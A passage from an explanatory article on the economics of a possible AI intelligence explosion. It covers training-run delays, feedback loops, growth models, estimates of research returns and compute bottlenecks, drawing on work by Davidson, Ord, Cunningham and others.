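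Evaluation probably has the most room to get faster. Repairs and human review take up most of the time in METR's test, and AI could do most of that work. But a developer would have to trust AI to check AI's work, and that decision is more about safety than speed.

The physical steps vary widely in how long they take. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that it got its first big data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024 by moving into an empty factory. A new site that needs its own power supply usually takes far longer. Davidson and colleagues say a chip factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. They base the 12-month figure on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which was doubling about once a year, and call the estimate rough. A company could shorten the wait by giving more of the first chips to its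 largest training runs.

At three months a generation, AI could go from novice to expert in six months only if two generations each covered half the human range. That isn't impossible, since a training run with much more compute or a much better algorithm can produce a large jump. Covering the same range through many quick generations would require training to become much faster.

### Whether retraining stops the acceleration

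In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, so there is no wait for new factories and training is the longest delay. Eth and Davidson take seriously the objection that progress could stay slow, however quickly good ideas arrive, if each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself and every successor takes months to train.

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that developers can use some of their progress to shorten training runs. Better algorithms reduce the computing that a run needs, and developers normally use the saving to train a more capable model. In one of their examples, runs start at two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

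They also point out that a training run doesn't have to last three months. Developers choose its length by weighing the price of compute, the likely fall in that price and the value of finishing early. When progress is fast, a model that trains for three months is out of date by the time it is ready, so developers have more reason to choose shorter runs.

If each run takes a fixed fraction *k* of the previous run's time, the run lengths form a shrinking series like Solomonoff's, and their total is the length of the first run divided by (1 − *k*). With a first run of two months, the total is 20 months if *k* = 0.9 and eight months if *k* = 0.75. For progress to keep accelerating, the developer has to shorten every run and still have enough efficiency left over to speed up research. Eth and Davidson admit that doing both may be impossible.

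Davidson's research note estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow this acceleration. He guesses that, once AI does all the research, AI software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. (He thinks the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.) To double the pace of the whole cycle, training also has to take half as long, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five, and acceleration takes only about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most. If a single software doubling were enough to double the pace, for example, retraining would raise the requirement from one to two.

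This calculation assumes developers can do half the computing in half the time. Some parts of training must happen one after another, and if those determine the length of the run, the delay would be much longer.

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models, one with retraining and one without. Both start just after AI has taken over AI research, when software quality doubles about once a month, which he estimated to be ten times the 2025 pace. The table shows the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model.

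| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here retraining multiplies the time by two to three and a half, far more than the 20% increase in the first calculation. Davidson attributes the difference to when training runs get shorter. In the spreadsheets, AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days. In the first calculation, research speeds up gradually, and developers have already shortened their runs by the time progress becomes very fast. AI has been taking over AI research gradually, which supports the 20% figure only if developers are shortening their runs as it does.

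Two features of the spreadsheets make the slowdown from retraining hard to interpret. The version with retraining uses half of its compute for training and half for research, while the other version uses all of it for research. Part of the slowdown therefore comes from having half as much compute for research, and the rest from waiting. The version with retraining also keeps training the same AI instead of training successors from scratch, which makes the slowdown smaller because there is never a fixed wait before an improvement starts to help. Davidson calls the work a rough note, and the table is best used for comparing scenarios.

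A minimum run length changes the result. If the two-month run that gets 25% shorter each time can never take less than a week, the first eight runs take 60, 45, 34, 25, 19, 14, 11 and 8 days, or about seven months in total. By then, the developer has used an efficiency gain of about 7.5 times to shorten the runs. Every later run takes a week. Without the minimum, infinitely many runs would finish within eight months.

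So shorter training runs can keep progress accelerating only for a while. Even so, a new generation of AI every week, each clearly better than the last, would be faster progress than almost anyone is prepared for.

The remaining workaround is to improve AI without retraining it. Better prompts, better tools and short bursts of extra training all take far less than three months. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual techniques of this kind often improved a particular skill as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase would. Davidson thinks such gains might allow a very fast takeoff without any retraining.

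*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers an AI agent that keeps redesigning the software around itself while the underlying model stays the same. The loop takes seconds, but it changes only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly. This seems right for prompts and tools, but it is less clear for reinforcement learning after pretraining, which by 2025 was already becoming longer and more important for what models can do. As that stage gets longer, though, it becomes a long training run itself and is no longer a quick workaround.

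### Three loops with different delays

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. Davidson and colleagues divide the possibilities into three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model. The main delay is the training run, at about three months.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them, which is the work that firms such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC do now. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print enough chips to matter, which takes many months.
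- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machinery that supply them. A new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. AI companies have direct access to their own software work and can generate data on it. But much chip-making knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and the experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

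Even if AI took over software and chip design on the same day, the software loop would have completed several cycles before the first new chips arrived in quantity. A software intelligence explosion, if one happens, would therefore probably be over or well advanced before hardware made much difference. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, the explosion would have to wait for better chips or more factories, and Davidson and colleagues expect it would then be more gradual.

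Davidson and colleagues think that the feedback loops with the longest delays are the most likely to sustain acceleration, and that the software loop, which could run in months, is the most likely to stop accelerating. A robot workforce that can build a second robot workforce has doubled itself, whereas finding a better algorithm doesn't guarantee finding another.

The delays aren't fixed either. AI might find ways to build factories faster, and a company in a hurry would work first on whatever takes effect soonest. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it would begin with improvements that need no retraining and, once those ran out, turn to chip designs that existing factories can print. But the gap between the loops is so large that it would probably remain even if the delays shrank considerably. If AI cut a three-year factory project to one year, the factory would still take four times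 as long as a training run does now.

### Design time and the gain from each generation

Ord separates how long each loop of self-improvement takes from how much improvement it brings. Most economic models of AI progress combine the two into a single growth rate that changes smoothly over time. In those models, if growth is faster than exponential, capability nearly always becomes infinite at some finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on leaving out design time, which he calls "generation time".

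He proves that when AI improves in separate generations, capability becomes infinite by some finite date only under two conditions:

1. The design times of all the generations add up to a finite total.
2. Capability keeps growing past every level as the generations go by.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite period only if design time shrinks fast enough and the gains per generation stay large enough. If design time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into the period, and since each adds a finite amount, capability stays finite however large the gains are. If design time does shrink fast enough, as in Solomonoff's series, even a small fixed gain per generation is sufficient.

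Ord uses two imaginary systems to show how sharp the dividing line is. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, the *n*th generation takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. The second system has an infinite explosion and the first does not, because 1/*n* shrinks just too slowly for the first system's total time to stay finite.

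Whether a system explodes in the strict sense, by reaching infinite capability in a finite time, can matter little in practice. The first system never does, but if its capability starts at 1, it reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth generation a number with 620 digits, all in about two units of time. The second system reaches infinite capability at around 100 units, but it takes 13.5 units to complete a million generations and has gained only about 14 points by then. The first system is therefore the greater concern for anyone worried about fast AI.

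Ord agrees that the pace of progress could be unmanageable even if it can't become infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring as much progress as ten years at the human rate.

The doubling time of AI capability can shrink even if the design cycle isn't getting faster. Suppose every generation takes exactly a year, and the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to six and then to three, although design time hasn't changed. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their design times directly, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

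He thinks design time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of loop has some minimum time before an improvement takes effect. Eth and Davidson mention an ultimate limit, the time signals take to cross a chip, but practical limits would probably apply much sooner.

If design time has a floor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate human researchers can manage. As AI takes over the research, design time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once design time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, as long as each generation still improves capability by the same percentage. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

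Suppose capability doubles every generation, the first generation takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. If design time could keep shrinking, infinitely many generations would finish within ten years. If design time has a floor of three months, the first 14 generations still take the same 7.7 years, so nobody could tell from the pace of progress during that time whether there was a floor. By then capability is doubling about every three months instead of once a year. The rest of the ten years leaves time for nine more doublings, a further 512-fold increase.

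Once design time stops falling, the gain per generation determines the pace of progress. Even with a new generation every week, progress is only linear if each one adds the same amount, and it slows if the gains shrink.

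## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. But if AI does the research, each improvement also enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. In a toy example from Eth and Davidson, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two systems, which write two papers a month.

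Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, infinitely many fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the work per doubling more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it grows by less than that.

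### The growth model

People on both sides of the argument use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth. For AI software, it looks like this, leaving out a constant that sets the units:

rate of improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much efficiency research loses when people work in parallel, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

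The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β. When a field grows steadily, *r* is the growth rate of its efficiency divided by the growth rate of its research effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

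Now let AI supply the labour. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives a rate of improvement of *A*^λ × *A*^(1 − β), or *A*^(1 + λ − β).
2. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *A*^(λ − β).
3. When *A* doubles, this growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long.
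4. Since β equals λ/*r*, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before.

The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold improvement | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 months | Fizzles: progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | Steady exponential growth |
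| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | Explodes: infinite after 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 months | Explodes: infinite after 3.4 months |

The infinities come from leaving out design time and physical limits, but *r* = 1 still separates progress that speeds up by itself from progress that doesn't.

Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters much less early on. A 32-fold improvement takes 5.9 months if *r* is 0.9 and 4.4 months if *r* is 1.1, although progress fizzles in the first case and explodes in the second. Even an *r* of 0.7 gives roughly a 30-fold improvement within a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of AI progress in 2025, counting gains from software and from more and better chips. So even if progress later fizzles, it could be very fast for the first year, when AI could already do all the research.

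λ doesn't move the dividing line, but it affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 0.5, the factor for *r* = 2 is 0.84 instead of 0.71, and the factor for *r* = 0.7 is 1.16 instead of 1.35. A low λ also limits the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. A thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

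### Estimates of *r*

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied ordinary industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study found that steady growth in these industries required ever more research effort. In the model's terms, β was above zero.

This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem, because *r* can be well above 1 while ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates that *r* has been about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be too high. People, not chips, did the research, so hardware progress did not explode. For the economy as a whole, *r* appears to be below 1, since research effort has grown faster than income per person.

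Estimates for software are closer to the dividing line. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared several statistical methods and applied them to several kinds of software. They estimated a value of about 0.8 for computer chess, using the record of the program Stockfish. The table shows their results for four other fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
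|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best way to use limited resources) | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers are probably the least like modern AI. The estimates can also depend heavily on a single discovery. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and a study that ended in 2019 would not have included the jump.

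Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision and report that an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI found *r* to be at least as high for language models. They also make a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

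They then adjusted these estimates by judgement. Better training methods multiply the gains from prompts, tools and faster thinking, which might raise *r* by a factor of up to two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They reduced it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and each increase in scale gave those researchers new easy ideas to find.

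This range covers nearly all of the disagreement. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of the range and 0.71 times as long at the top. The adjustments are as large as the differences between the measurements, so the final range reflects Eth and Davidson's judgement at least as much as the data.

Eventually, *r* must reach zero as software approaches its physical limits, but Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that those limits are close to human ability. They also infer that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over research sooner, because fewer good ideas will have been used up.

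### Why past data cannot settle the question

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, published by Epoch AI, that the existing data cannot show whether *r* is above 1. They made two estimates of *r* for language models, one of which measured research effort by the number of published papers. The central value of that estimate was above 1 and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning.

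They also measured research effort from OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, which put growth in research effort at about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year over the same period, so *r* comes to about 0.96. Whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore depends on which of two reasonable measures of effort is used.

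Neither measure captures all the research that contributed. Counting only language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which came largely from computer vision. The count of AI company staff omits university researchers, whose total effort has probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the measured growth of effort and so raise *r*. But university methods may be less useful to companies if they don't work at the scale of the largest models.

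The data on progress are also thin. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it. A useful measure of research effort should predict progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0), but Erdil and colleagues often found no measure that did. This doesn't show that research is useless, because effort and efficiency both tend to rise smoothly, and two smooth curves contain little information about how one affects the other.

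Even perfect data from the past might not help much in predicting how fast AI could improve itself, because economists built the Jones model for research effort and productivity that grow by a few percent a year, whereas AI could multiply research effort by thousands within a few years. The model also has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, which is impossible when experiments take days.

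The model also represents better software as more AI researchers, not smarter ones, but even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to research. We don't know how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one who is twice as capable. If it would take a great many, the feedback is stronger than the estimates suggest. But capability may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make the feedback weaker.

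Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead of more analysis of old data:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much software progress comes from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

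They admit that the last kind may require as much compute as a leading company's training run, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be much less reliable, but companies could do it within a week.

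### The apple-picking model

A single value of *r* also assumes that human and AI researchers search the same stock of ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, though slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

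share of apples left = *h* × e^(−human work − agent work) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−human work)

where each kind of work is spending multiplied by picking speed. As agent work increases, the first term shrinks to nothing and the second stays the same.

Suppose a tree starts with 100 apples, 60 of them within an agent's reach, and people have already picked half of the low apples and half of the high ones. The agent quickly picks the remaining 30 low apples, leaving 20 high ones that it can't reach. A second agent of the same kind would have nothing to pick. People then keep picking the high apples, taking the same percentage of what is left each month as before. The agent causes a one-time jump in progress but no lasting increase in the rate of progress.

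Evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. In a public contest to train a small neural network to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Four recent records were credited partly to AI systems, and the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each. Muon, a training method people invented during the contest, had saved 21%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on similar code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet groundbreaking research.

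Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent's work on such a problem was worth between a week and a month of a professional's time, but that running the agent twice did not double that value. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR test on the GPT-2 contest that had the same result. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain and kept producing gains for longer.

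The model allows for self-sustaining acceleration, because the improvements that one agent finds can help the next agent find harder ones. For this to happen, according to Cunningham and Shetty, the improvements that agents find after their METR time horizon doubles must more than double the time horizon of the next generation. This requires many improvements that are slightly too hard for current agents to find. Cunningham and Shetty expect more of these in prompts and tools, where agents can test ideas with little compute, than in pretraining, where each test takes a lot of time and compute.

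This weakens the case for using a historical *r* to predict what happens when AI takes over. People produced nearly all the progress in those data, and they could find the harder ideas. An AI workforce that could not, however large, would run out of ideas sooner than the historical trend suggests. But each new model extends the range of ideas AI can find. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows more than fourfold in eight months, so the evidence from spring 2026 probably understates what agents will be able to do at the end of the year. If companies release new models every few months, the jumps may also blend into a smooth curve that looks just like lasting acceleration.

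### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by not specifying exactly how people, AI and compute combine to produce research. They only ask how strongly each quantity in the feedback loop responds to the one before it. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

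The first number, the returns to research, is *r* again, but research effort now includes experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, as well as human labour. The second is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms get more efficient. In the simpler model, AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, so the last two numbers multiply to one and the condition reduces to *r* > 1.

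For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found values for two of the three numbers:

- For the returns to research, they used 1. They took algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year, and human research staff and experiment compute to be roughly tripling too.
- For the response of capability to efficiency, they used 6.5. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 went with a gain of 6.5 ECI points, and they assumed that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

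They had almost no direct evidence of how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, the condition holds if one extra ECI point increases research effort by at least 15%. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points, so a year in which efficiency triples adds about seven. If those seven points also triple research effort, the extra effort exactly offsets the greater difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress continues at a steady pace. If they more than triple it, progress speeds up.

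The comparison for AI covers the 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If research effort also rose fourfold, it grew by about 9% per point.

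Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required research effort to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or about 12. (The 15% rate compounds continuously, which is equivalent to nearly 17% per point, so 1.15^16 gives a smaller figure.) On these numbers, the feedback loop has a strength of about 0.56, below the threshold of 1.

A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. With a strength of 0.56, each 10% improvement in efficiency leads to a further 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, which adds up to about 23%. If the strength stayed constant, the same growth in staff and chips would eventually produce progress about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. That progress would slow down if staff and chips stopped growing.

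### How much the result could change

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from employees' own impressions. Thomas Kwa of METR made another estimate in its *Notes*, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He inferred that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. A doubling would mean about 4% per point.

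Productivity at human tasks also differs from research effort, because much of that effort consists of experiments run on chips. If human labour contributed a third of research effort and nothing else changed, making people four times as productive would multiply total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% for each of the 16 points. The dates also don't quite match, because the employees were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point figure refers to Opus 4.8.

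These corrections all make the loop look weaker, but the returns to research are uncertain and could be high enough to make it look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Some cover only pretraining, while the highest covers every stage of building a model. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples every year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% observed. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. The conclusion that AI was below the threshold therefore depends on which published estimate one uses.

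More recent data on research effort might lower the estimate of *r* again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the threefold rate the calculation assumes, companies are putting in more work for each gain in efficiency.

Algorithmic progress has also been faster for large models than for small ones. This may be because some improvements help only when training compute is growing, in which case past progress overstates what AI could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods suited to large training runs because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small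 runs. It is unclear how many such methods exist, because there has been little reason to look for them so far.

The strength of the loop can also change as AI improves. Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, even a 100-fold gain in that part cuts the total cost by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

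An acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. The feedback loop requires AI that is good at finding better algorithms, which computers can often test automatically, but it can continue without AI getting better at running a business or judging which scientific questions matter. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew at an ordinary pace.

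Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, discussed an earlier version in a July 2026 note for METR. They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said the most uncertain link was how much greater capability speeds up algorithmic progress. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

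### Why the loop may be getting stronger

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of the early models was much use to them. The later of the 16 points may likewise have helped more than the earlier ones. In an invented example, the first eight points make researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight bring the total to four times. The later rate would then be about 14% per point, almost at the threshold, even though the average is still 9%.

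There is also some direct evidence that AI's research decisions are improving. Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Progress can be fast even if the feedback loop is weak, so speed alone can't show whether the loop has passed the threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a similar threshold using an idea from epidemiology. His "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above one, each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size, just as each infected person in a growing epidemic infects more than one other.

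In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on compute or staff speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could pass the threshold of one and see almost no difference at first, especially if its development cycles are long. The reproduction number can fall below one again as ideas get harder to find, which would end the acceleration.

Burtsev adds that the whole industry could pass the threshold before any single company does. Suppose there are two similar companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, because ideas spread, 0.4 at the other. Neither company would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one. A calculation based on one company's employees and models, like the one for Anthropic, could miss this.

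## Whether more thinking can replace compute for experiments

Once AI can do the research, a company could have a million AI researchers within days, but it would still have the same number of chips. Suppose each researcher has an idea that takes 1,000 chips one day to test, and the company has 100,000 chips for experiments. It can test 100 ideas a day, and the other 999,900 researchers have to wait.

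In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he isn't convinced by it. Machine learning depends on experiments because nobody can tell by reasoning alone which changes to a model will help. AI could speed up research by designing better experiments and wasting less compute. But the sceptic argues that this speedup won't last, because ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes more experiments than the one before. Once the experiments are as efficient as they can be, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

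Research labour can replace some compute, because a careful researcher can rule out a bad idea by thinking about it or run a small test instead of a large one. People disagree about how much compute labour can replace if labour grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe such cases with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

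*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour (human and AI), and *Y* is the pace of software progress, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

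If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and labour and compute are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and they are complements, which means that a shortage of either holds back the other. In that case *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the formula reduces to

maximum *Y* = α^(1/ρ) × *K*

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and today's chips (*K* = 1), if ρ is −0.2, even unlimited labour could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), or 32. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. The table shows how many times faster progress gets as labour grows.

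| ρ | σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

This number is hard to measure from small changes in labour. Doubling the workforce raises output by 33% in the first row of the table and 41% in the last, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. With a million times the labour, output in the two rows differs by a factor of 500. Davidson notes that most economic studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and he calls extrapolating from them to an intelligence explosion "heroic".

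Economists have nonetheless estimated ρ for other industries. Davidson has heard that their estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Epoch AI researchers used an estimated σ of about 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't fully reconstruct that calculation, but a σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six.

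The weight α also matters more than Davidson suggests. He sets it at one half and treats it as less important than ρ. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, α is the share of research spending that goes to compute today, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. For ρ = −0.2, raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, while reducing α to one third raises the ceiling to 243.

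Even a low ceiling allows fast progress at first. At six times today's pace, a year of progress takes two months. But progress then slows, because the ceiling limits research effort and a fixed amount of effort produces less as ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI labour raises effort to 32 times today's level and keeps it there, and that each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last (λ = 1 and β = 0.5 in the Jones model). If the first doubling takes a week, the first ten take about 17 months. Software is then roughly a thousand times as efficient, but progress has slowed to today's pace.

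### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of AI companies, because factories are a poor guide to AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on relative prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of the shift gives σ:

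ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples. If σ is 1, it doubles, and if σ is zero, it doesn't change, because the company needs compute and employees in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when they measured compute in ordinary units of calculation. By this estimate, labour can easily replace compute. In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how well small tests predict large ones. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't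 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Both versions are based on the companies' shift in spending from wages towards compute over the decade. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply. Since the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, they must have been using it to replace labour. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. If the companies spent a growing share on experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them.

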